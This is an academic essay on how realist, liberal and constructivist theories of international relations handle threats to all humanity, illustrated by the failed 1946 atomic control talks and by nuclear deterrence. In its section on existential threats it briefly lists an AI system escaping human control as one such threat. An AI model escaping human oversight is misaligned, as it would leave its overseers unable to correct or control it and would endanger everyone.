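# Realism, Liberalism and Constructivism on Threats to Humanity as a Whole

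## Three theories of security and threats to all humanity

International relations is the branch of political science that studies why states arm, form alliances, trade, fight and sign treaties. It has three main families of theory. Realists explain what states do mainly by the lack of any authority above them, liberals mainly by institutions, trade and domestic politics, and constructivists mainly by ideas and identities. Scholars built all three to explain what states do to each other. Since 1945 states have also faced dangers that could destroy them all, nuclear war first among them, and critics doubt that the theories can deal with these dangers.

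The British scholar Martin Wight wrote in the 1960s that "international theory is the theory of survival", and Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, finds the same premise, mostly unexamined, in leading works from every school of thought. Governments use similar language. The United States and France say they would use nuclear weapons to defend vital interests, and Russia says it would use them to protect its sovereignty and territory. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Yet these weapons, used in large numbers, could kill everyone, including people in the countries that own them. Why do governments that rank survival above everything else tolerate dangers that could destroy them all at once?

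### Anarchy and the security dilemma

All three theories have to deal with anarchy, here meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. Anarchy in this sense is not chaos, and it is compatible with trade, treaties and long periods of peace. The realist John Mearsheimer, interviewed in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), called its practical consequence the "911 problem", because a state under attack has no emergency number to call. Theorists focus mostly on great powers, the states strong enough that their choices shape the security of all the others. They use the term "referent object" for the thing a security policy aims to keep safe. This is usually the state, but it could be individual people or humanity.

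Under anarchy, a security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safe make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. It differs from plain rivalry because it can trap even states that want only to keep what they have. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compared a state with a householder. Someone who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever its original intention. The political scientist John Herz had described the same problem in 1950.

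### Realism: how much power is enough?

Realism is the family of theories in which anarchy makes states put their own survival and relative power first. Realists disagree about why this happens and about when states stop seeking more power.

Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics among Nations* (1948) founded classical realism, argued that people naturally want to dominate others and that states act on this urge on a larger scale. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) instead explains state behavior by the structure of the international system. In his account, states want to survive, and because nobody protects them, they must look after themselves. Their aims are still fairly moderate, since they try to keep their position in the system and don't need more power once they have balanced against a dangerous rival.

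Scholars call this moderate view defensive realism, and they usually count Jervis as a defensive realist. He argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Where defence has the advantage and other states can recognise defensive weapons, a state can arm without frightening them much.

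Mearsheimer's version, offensive realism, is harsher. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, lists the five "bedrock assumptions" behind it:

1. The system is anarchic.
2. Great powers have some capacity to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of states.
5. States act rationally.

From these assumptions Mearsheimer deduced that great powers will fear each other and try to maximise their share of world power, ideally until each is the only great power in its region. His deduction depends mostly on the third assumption. Waltz claimed to need only anarchy and the wish to survive, but Mearsheimer replied in the 2006 interview that with only those two "the Waltzian train never gets out of the station". If all states want only to survive, and all of them know this, none has a reason to be afraid.

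Snyder spotted a gap in the deduction. Waltz could accept nearly everything on the list and still conclude that states stop at "enough" security. Endless expansion follows only if great powers also value extra security very highly even when they already have a lot of it. Snyder also noticed that the security dilemma then largely disappears, because if every great power really is looking for a chance to expand, the others' fears are correct. More recent critics question the list itself. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, disputes the assumptions about uncertainty, rationality and the primacy of survival. Rendall (2022) asks why some great powers, from Napoleonic France to Putin's Russia, have been so reckless if security is the main aim.

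Mearsheimer's later article *War and International Politics* defines the realist idea of survival broadly. A state survives if it keeps its territory, people and resources and still decides its own policy at home and abroad. By that definition, losing a province is already a survival problem. This helps explain how a government can risk total destruction to avoid a partial loss and still sincerely say it is putting survival first.

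### Liberalism: when cooperation pays

Liberalism is the family of theories in which institutions, trade and domestic politics can make cooperation between states worthwhile. It has little to do with "liberal" as a label in party politics. McGlinchey, Walters and Scheinpflug (2017), in *International Relations Theory*, trace the tradition to Immanuel Kant, who thought that states ruled by their citizens would seldom choose war, and to the League of Nations, whose collapse in 1939 gave realism the chance to gain influence. Kant's idea developed into the democratic peace, the claim that democracies do not fight one another.

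The modern argument about institutions accepts much of the realist position. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane agreed that states are self-interested and that nobody rules them, but argued that they still build institutions because these make agreements easier to reach, provide information about who is keeping them, and give each state a reputation to lose. Institutions also let governments link separate issues. Jenny Xiao, then a doctoral student in the field, gave the example of an arms agreement linked to trade, where a state that breaks its promise on weapons faces higher tariffs. In this view, states care chiefly about their own gains, whereas realists expect them to worry about relative gains, meaning what they get compared with what a rival gets.

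Trade discourages war because the more commerce a war would disrupt, the more people at home have reason to oppose it. Andrew Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997) explains what a state wants abroad entirely through its domestic politics. Individuals and groups press their demands, and the government represents some of them and neglects others. How compatible different states' aims are then matters more than which state has the bigger army. Moravcsik argues that a great power has no fixed interest determined by its position in the international system, so an observer has to look at who influences its government.

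### Constructivism: where enemies come from

Wendt (1992) complained in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* that neither camp explains where interests come from. Realists and most liberals take self-interested states as given and then argue about how they behave. Constructivism is the family of theories in which ideas, identities and norms determine what states want and whom they fear. A norm is a shared standard of what a proper state does or does not do.

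Alexander Wendt argues that "anarchy is what states make of it". States, like people, act towards things according to what those things mean to them. British missiles do not alarm the United States as Soviet missiles did, though both could destroy American cities. Whether one state sees another as a friend or an enemy therefore depends on the shared understanding they have built up by dealing with each other, rather than on anarchy or the distribution of weapons. Wendt concludes that looking after oneself and distrusting everyone is a habit that states acquired, not something that anarchy forces on them.

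In later work Wendt described three "cultures" of anarchy, in which states see each other as enemies, rivals or friends. States' interests can also change. Xiao points out that nineteenth-century great powers counted colonies as part of the national interest, which hardly any government would do now. But Wendt did not claim that change is easy. He agreed with the realists that the states of his day lived in a competitive, self-help world, and disagreed only about why.

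Each camp can find support in the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but Jervis recalls that this fleet also left Germany's colonies and trade at Britain's mercy, which the Germans understood far better than the British did. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. This is close to a textbook security dilemma, except that the German fleet was in fact aimed at Britain, as Jervis concedes. An offensive realist would say the fears were justified.

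Liberals find the case harder to explain, since Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers and fought anyway. A liberal who follows Moravcsik would look instead at the shipbuilders, officers and nationalist leagues that gained from a bigger German navy. Constructivists can point out that the United States was building a large fleet in the same years and that Britain chose to accommodate it. Realists can answer that the American army was small and an ocean away. Like most single cases, this one does not settle the argument.

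### Two games

Theorists often reduce these disagreements to two games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, the hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all keep their posts, but one who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The tables rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with player A's ranking first in each cell.

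**Stag hunt**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The two games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting is better whatever the other side does, so both players defect and get their third choice when they could have had their second. In the stag hunt, a player who trusts the other to cooperate should cooperate too, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other will.

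How much trust is enough? Write CC for the value of mutual cooperation, DD for mutual defection, CD for cooperating while the other defects and DC for the reverse. A player in the stag hunt should cooperate if the probability *p* that the other will cooperate satisfies

*p* > (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

Suppose a player values mutual cooperation (CC) at 4, defecting while the other cooperates (DC) at 3, mutual defection (DD) at 2, and cooperating while the other defects (CD) at 0. The player then needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. If being let down does little harm (CD = 1.5), one-third is enough. If it means ruin (CD = −10), the player needs to be about 92% sure. Jervis made the same point when he wrote that the fear of being exploited "most strongly drives the security dilemma".

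Realists tend to expect the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats on an arms deal gains on its rival and nobody will punish it. Defensive realists also see stag hunts, in which states content with what they have still arm out of fear. Liberals mostly begin from the prisoner's dilemma too, but they assume the players meet repeatedly, so that a state that cheats now loses a partner later. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, added that this works only if each side can tell cooperation from cheating. A constructivist would ask why the players value the outcomes as they do. Two states that value each other's losses as enemies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may be in a stag hunt if they are friends, even with the same weapons and the same choice.

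Both games leave a lot out, and the 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that they are usually inadequate models of the problem. They are still useful for seeing what a theorist has assumed.

### Dangers to everyone

A collective threat is a danger that harms all states whoever causes it, such as climate change or an ordinary pandemic. An existential threat is the extreme case, a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that the definition common among scholars of the subject covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. The usual examples are a nuclear winter (the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities could bring), an engineered pandemic and an AI system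 that escapes human control. Whether climate change is also an existential threat is disputed.

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, focused on threats that people create, and included the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. He proposed making humankind the referent object of security policy, and warned that treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse. The obvious example is an arms race. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credited him with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk. But they asked in their subtitle whether the result would be "safeguarding humanity or globalising power", which is a fair concern about anyone who offers to act for humanity.

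Existential threats also weaken one of realism's more comforting ideas. After describing the security dilemma, Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?" Much of his answer was that states are far harder to kill than people. A large country can be cheated once, wait to learn a rival's intentions, and still recover. The sea gave Britain that margin of safety after the Napoleonic Wars, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, lacked it and constantly meddled in its neighbours' affairs. No state has such a margin against a danger that destroys everyone, and being bigger than its rivals would not give it one.

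### How a theory can miss them

Every theory leaves things out. McGlinchey and colleagues compare theories to maps of an underground railway, which show stations and lines but omit banks and public toilets. Mearsheimer made a similar point in 2006 when interviewers asked him about Al-Qaeda. He said that realism is about states and has no place for terrorist groups, and that including them would only dilute it. This defence is reasonable for terrorism but works less well for extinction, which would destroy every state. Unlike a sensible omission, a blind spot is something relevant to a theory's purpose that the theory's own concepts lead it to omit, discount or leave unexplained. This can happen in three ways.

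A theory of security may not include humanity as something to protect. Realism is the clear case, since each state protects itself and no one is responsible for protecting humanity as a whole. But most liberals also begin with self-interested states, and Considine notes that even Wendt gave states a basic desire to preserve themselves that exists before they interact with others. Constructivism leaves room for a different answer because identities can change and "we" could come to mean the species, though this possibility alone is not a reason to expect such a change.

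A theory may also discount rare total losses. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 84% (1 − (5/6)^10). Ord's estimate is his own judgement rather than a measurement. Spread evenly over a century, a one-in-six risk is about 0.7% per four-year term, which a leader can easily ignore next to a rival who is arming now, even though the risk over many terms is dangerous.

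The omission and the discount can also work together. Suppose that racing to develop a dangerous technology brings a state a gain *g* but adds a probability *q* of a catastrophe, with a loss of *L* to the state and a much larger loss of *H* to humanity as a whole. A state that counts only its own loss will race whenever *g* is greater than *qL*, but the race is a net loss for humanity whenever *g* is less than *qH*. Between these two thresholds is a wide range in which a government can be perfectly rational, as Mearsheimer's fifth assumption holds, and still do something terrible for humanity. The range is wider still if the government underestimates *q*.

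Finally, a theory may not let us predict when states will cooperate. Jervis and Keohane both give good lists of conditions that make cooperation more likely, but these lists are not enough to forecast it. One can nearly always find some of the conditions in place after a treaty and some of them missing after a failure. Wendt's slogan that anarchy is what states make of it has the same weakness, but more severely. It is compatible with both an arms race and disarmament, and to predict which will happen, one would already need to know what states are about to do. This vagueness is tolerable in ordinary diplomacy, but cooperation against an existential threat may be useless if it comes a year late.

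### What the discipline studies

There is fairly strong evidence that scholars neglect some of these dangers, though most of it comes from counting articles. *Public Health Research in Mainstream International Relations Outlets* (2020), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, used a database of 8,710 articles published in twelve leading journals between 1980 and 2017. Public health came last of 34 topics, with 0.5% of the articles. An earlier Duck of Minerva post reported that fewer than 2% of articles in the top journals dealt with the environment. American scholars in the same survey ranked climate change among the greatest global threats, but only 7% of them named environmental politics as even a secondary field of research.

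Counts of articles on climate change alone vary with the method. Sending, Øverland and Hornburg found in *Climate Change and International Relations* that 0.77% of articles in five top journals between 2015 and 2019 were about it. An analysis on the website E-International Relations covered 25 journals from 2017 to 2021 and found the subject in 6% of articles, often only as a case for testing a theory. The gap probably reflects the second analysis's looser criteria and wider set of journals more than growing interest.

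None of these numbers measures work on existential threats specifically. That research exists, but mostly outside international relations. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, reviewed 3,437 documents on global catastrophe and extinction. *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, published by E-International Relations, says that discussion of existential risks is largely confined to moral and applied philosophy. *Is IR going extinct?*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that the discipline has no framework for extinction.

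Nuclear weapons are the major exception. Scholars of international relations have written an enormous amount about them since 1945, so the complaint has to be about how they study the danger. Xiao's example is Jervis's argument that nuclear weapons make war between great powers unwinnable because the damage to each side would be far too great. The argument may well be right, but it covers only the harm to the two belligerents and leaves out the harm to everyone else on the planet.

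## The failed attempt to control atomic energy, 1945–1946

In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each presented the United Nations with a plan to rid the world of atomic weapons. Neither plan came into force, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads between them. Realists explain the failure by arguing that no great power will hand its best weapon to an organisation that cannot protect it. But there are several other possible causes, and the realist explanation depends on an estimate of the danger that does not come from realism itself.

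### From Bohr's warning to the Acheson–Lilienthal report

Some scientists raised the problem of controlling atomic energy before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on control. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr predicted an arms race but gave no details of how control would work (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy might start a race. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

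The Americans now needed a proposal. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. They finished in March 1946. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious solution of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban.

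One objection to inspection was that peaceful and military work are nearly the same until late in the process. A reactor can supply power and also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what operators intended at every step from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium plant. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank, track where scientists worked and look into industrial secrets, and each question would imply that the host country was cheating. Good scientists would not want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind and be unable to look for kinds of factory they did not know about.

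Barnard and colleagues thought rivalry was a bigger problem than any of this. As long as each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat first. This is the security dilemma, which Herz described four years later.

### What the authority would have owned

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. They counted an activity as dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, large reactors and separation plants, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives.

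Governments and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build power stations. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive to make it useless for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power might end up in national or private hands.

Under this system, any uranium mine that the authority did not run would be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector would not have to judge anyone's intentions. Under a simple ban, an inspector who found a mine would still have to learn where the uranium went. Finding an illegal mine would be a "danger signal" that gave other governments time to act. The consultants admitted that a state might hide a mine or a plant, but thought the whole chain from mine to bomb was too big to conceal. If the authority suspected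 a secret plant, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state to let inspectors in.

Barnard and colleagues proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if one state seized those on its territory, its rivals could do the same. They did not expect UN guards to prevent a seizure. This part of the plan was designed in case the authority, or even the UN, collapsed, despite the plan's reputation for idealism.

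Several technical assumptions behind the plan turned out to be wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing does not work as the consultants believed, and Baruch himself warned in 1946 that the public overrated it. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that by the 1950s geologists had found uranium to be much more common than previously thought, which made control of the mines unworkable. The consultants also wrote that fusion would not be possible on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in November 1952. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the authority to do research partly for that reason, but the authority would have had to expand enormously within a few years to keep up.

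### Baruch, Gromyko and the deadlock

The report left the timetable to the negotiators. The United States could keep making bombs during the talks and even after the authority began work, but would eventually have to stop. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save another country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In his speech of 14 June, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the authority but centred the plan on punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted no veto to protect a state that broke the atomic agreement. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within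 twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the system was working, and it would release its secrets in stages.

Zaidi and Dafoe say that the plan also required an early survey of Soviet resources but no comparable American disclosure at that point. They call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process early and lose very little.

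Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once, when only the United States had any, and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to OSTI's *International control*, part of a US Energy Department history, he wanted to consider enforcement only after the ban was in place, and he later rejected Baruch's proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

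| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous plants** | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
| **American bombs** | The US gives them up at a stage still to be negotiated | The US gives them up once control is working | The US destroys them within three months |
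| **Violations** | Early warning lets other states respond | Fixed penalties with no veto | Each state's own laws apply, and the veto stays |

At the end of December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the commission issued two more reports, admitting a stalemate in the last one in May 1948, and the talks were suspended in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August.

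Much of the argument was about the veto, but it probably mattered less than the order of the steps. As Zaidi and Dafoe observe, the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which other states could make whatever the Security Council's voting rules. The order of the steps determined which side would be vulnerable first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union was building its own bombs, and under Gromyko's plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone had checked for this.

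### The realist explanation

A liberal might have expected a deal here, since an arms race would cost both sides a great deal and the proposed authority would have supplied the information that Keohane thought institutions were good for. Joseph Grieco explained why that may not be enough in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), where he argued that liberals like Keohane misunderstand what realists mean by anarchy. Liberals worry mainly that a partner will cheat. Realists also worry about a partner that keeps its word but gains more from the deal, because it may later turn that advantage into military power. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

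*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain and *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. A state with *k* = 0 cares only about its own gain, as liberals usually assume. Between close allies *k* should be small, and between enemies it should be large.

Suppose a deal is worth 10 to one state and 14 to its rival, and that *k* is 5. Then

*U* = 10 − 5(14 − 10) = −10

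If refusing is worth zero, the state turns down a deal that would have made it better off. With these gains, it would accept only if *k* were below 2.5.

Now suppose that refusing starts an arms race, which brings a catastrophe worth −1,000 to each side with probability *p*. Both sides lose the same amount, so the gap is zero and *k* does not affect the loss. Refusing is worth −1,000*p*, so the state refuses whenever *p* is below 1%. If the state cared much more about the gap, with *k* = 20, the deal would be worth −70 and the state would refuse whenever *p* was below 7%.

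Under Grieco's formula, then, a state can take a shared catastrophe into account. Whether it accepts a deal depends on how likely its leaders think the catastrophe is and how much they expect the deal to reduce that likelihood. If some risk *r* remains after the deal, the state in the first example accepts only when *p* − *r* is more than 1%. An American official who expected the Soviets to cheat, or a Soviet official who expected the Americans to walk out halfway, could have thought nuclear war quite likely and still seen little point in signing.

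The formula fits the events of 1946 fairly well. The consultants' strategic balance was meant to bring *W* − *V* close to zero once the plan was in full operation. The problem was the transition, when one side or the other would have a large temporary advantage. The Americans also had reason to fear the final balance. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* mentions that the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces while Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe, so equality in atomic weapons would have left the Soviet Union stronger on the ground. But nobody measured *k* in 1946, and assuming a large enough *k* can explain almost any refusal after the fact.

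### When do relative gains matter?

Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter most, and *k* should therefore be large, when there are only two states. If there are others, two states that make a deal both gain on the outsiders, and a state that refuses because its partner would gain slightly more may fall behind everyone else. This argument gives liberals little help with 1946, when only two states mattered. A research proposal on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, also objects that Snidal's result does not hold for public goods, meaning benefits nobody can be kept from sharing. Safety from nuclear war is largely a public good. States outside the agreement would enjoy it too, so the signatories would not gain on them.

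Robert Powell argued that states need not care about the gap in gains for its own sake, but that it matters when a rival could use its advantage in a war that would do little enough damage to be worth fighting. If war would be ruinous for both sides, a state can accept the same unequal deal without much fear. In the formula, *k* can therefore change with the military situation.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Powell's model seems more useful here. In 1946 the United States had a few bombs and the Soviet Union had a large army, but neither could be sure of destroying the other, so a war between them was still thinkable. If Powell is right, atomic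 control was hardest to agree on when there were the fewest weapons to dismantle, and it should have become easier once both sides had enough to ruin each other.

### Was either side sincere?

Another explanation, which needs no formula, is that Stalin had already decided to build the bomb. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained that the delegation seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. The next month Molotov suggested offering permanent international control with special inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin approved.

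Holloway cautions that this apparent concession does not show that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan helped with that. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

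The Americans were not all sincere either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the consultants believed in their plan, but that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. A liberal who follows Moravcsik would expect such division inside a government, and would also look at who changed the plan between March and June. Baruch seems to have disliked being a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and he may have wanted to protect private companies, since he left them more of the mining and refining. These motives help explain why the American offer became tougher, but they probably don't explain why the negotiations failed, because Stalin's programme was well under way before Baruch took the job.

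The United States and Britain had built the bomb without telling their Soviet ally, which learned about it from spies. Summerscales reports that Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, thought that hiding facts of nature would only push the Soviets into building a bomb in secret. Oppenheimer later criticised his government for advocating openness while guarding its own secrets, and for relying on UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. A constructivist could go further and argue that secrecy helped turn an ally into an enemy, though Stalin had his own reasons to distrust Roosevelt and Churchill. Bohr's advice might have produced more trust, but the two leaders did not follow it, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the idea now.

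The two sides could also have failed simply because they disagreed about terms. An agreement on atomic energy might last for decades, so each side had a reason to hold out for its preferred order of steps rather than accept a bad bargain. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. This verdict is plausible, and it makes very difficult any estimate of how much concern about relative gains contributed.

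### Does a correct prediction count against realism?

A realist can reply that the failure to control atomic energy counts in realism's favor. The theory implies that great powers will not give up control of their most powerful weapons under anarchy, and in 1946 they did not. Because realists would have predicted the failure, they can argue that it does not reveal a blind spot in their theory.

The reply rebuts the claim that realists cannot make sense of the case. But the failure was easy to predict, and liberalism, realism's main rival, would probably have predicted it too. Suppose a realist had given the talks a 95% chance of failing, and a liberal who knew about the mutual distrust and the Soviet bomb programme had given them 80%. The failure then favours realism by only about 1.2 to 1 (95/80), whereas a success would have favoured liberalism by 4 to 1 (20/5).

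The prediction also depends on leaders' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe, which realists have to take from outside their theory. A state that puts its survival first should refuse control only if it thinks the risk is low, or that the agreement would do little to reduce it. Anarchy may explain some of the doubt about the agreement, since no one could enforce it, but we cannot infer from it what leaders believed about the risk or whether they had thought about it carefully. Two governments in the same position, with the same rival and the same *k*, could make opposite choices because one put the risk at 0.5% and the other at 5%.

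A low estimate of the threat was partly excusable. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, enough to destroy cities but not humanity. The existential threat would come from the much larger arsenals that would follow if the talks failed, and a government worried about the Soviet army or the American monopoly could easily discount those. But the danger of an arms race was already known. Barnard and colleagues wrote that they wanted a workable plan before the race gained so much momentum "that it cannot be stopped".

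This blind spot is a form of discounting. Realists can include the catastrophe in their calculations, but their theory gives them no particular reason to ask whether leaders have estimated it properly, and they can count a refusal as rational even when it rests on a careless estimate. Some realists later came to favour world government because they accepted that states would keep failing in this way, so predicting the failure of control does not amount to defending anarchy.

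## Nuclear deterrence, the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms

After the talks on atomic control failed, the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Many realists think it has worked very well. The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. But during the Cuban missile crisis neither leader fully controlled his own forces, and warning systems have several times given false alarms of an attack. It is hard to tell how much of the long peace came from deterrence and how much from luck.

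### How deterrence should work

A strong defence can stop an attack, but *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) points out that a state relying on deterrence may be unable to stop one. Such a state instead threatens to punish the attacker so severely that winning would not be worth it.

Deterrence works only if a state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an enemy's first strike for it to retaliate. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that comparing the size of two arsenals is misleading, because one old bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern missiles on the ground. Waltz added that a state must not have to fire early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that its weapons must not be liable to accidental or unauthorised use.

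When two rivals both have second-strike forces, each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, thought that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of its people and wreck at least half of its industry. Waltz considered such figures absurdly high, since hardly any government would accept losing even two cities for what it could win in a war.

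Mutual destruction makes an all-out attack foolish, but it also makes it hard to believe that an American president would retaliate for an attack on West Berlin and so sacrifice his own country. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose, a president can take a smaller step, such as sending troops up the motorway to Berlin, that makes events more likely to get out of hand. The other side must then decide whether to go on sharing the risk. Kennedy read a memo by Schelling along these lines during the Berlin crisis of July 1961. Gavin recounts in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* that Schelling wanted any nuclear strikes to convey a message to Soviet leaders, and considered the destruction of the target "incidental".

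A little algebra shows why a small risk can be enough. Suppose a challenger would gain *G* by winning a crisis and lose *L* in a nuclear war, and that pressing on leads to war with probability *q*. It should back down if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*

If *L* is a hundred times *G*, a risk of 1% is enough to deter it. But the risk has to be real, or at least look real, because Schelling's threat would stop working if both governments knew that no crisis could escape their control.

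In 1965 Glenn Snyder identified a complication that scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. The surer two states are that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, the safer it is for them to fight smaller ones. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Pakistan has provoked India more since it tested its own in 1998. The paradox conflicts with Schelling's argument, because small wars are safe only if nobody expects them to escalate, while Schelling's threat depends on people fearing that they will.

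### Was there a nuclear revolution?

Waltz's main claim is that nuclear weapons make governments careful. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s with vague plans because they expected an easy victory. Leaders who face a nuclear rival can see that they might lose everything, even if they misjudge the balance of forces. This holds even for bad or foolish leaders, as long as they dislike catastrophic risks. Waltz therefore thought a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world more peaceful.

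Robert Jervis developed a broader theory of a "nuclear revolution". If each side has a secure second-strike force, which can destroy the other side even after being attacked first, each remains safe even if its rival builds far more weapons. The security dilemma should therefore become much milder. Jervis expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and political outcomes that depended little on who had more warheads.

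The first two predictions did well. Jervis wrote in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* in 1988 that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973. John Mueller objected that the memory of the world wars would have kept the peace anyway. Jervis replied that a government can hope to win a conventional war quickly, as Germany did against France in 1940, or can stop fighting when its losses grow too high, whereas a nuclear war might destroy both sides within hours. Jervis's argument seems stronger, though we cannot know how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

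Governments' behaviour between crises fits the theory much less well. In the roundtable that Gavin introduced, Nina Tannenwald observes that leaders who believed the theory would have kept small arsenals and seen no need for missile defences. Instead the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and kept looking for ways to escape their vulnerability. Jervis attributed this to "conventionalization", the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons as if they were ordinary ones.

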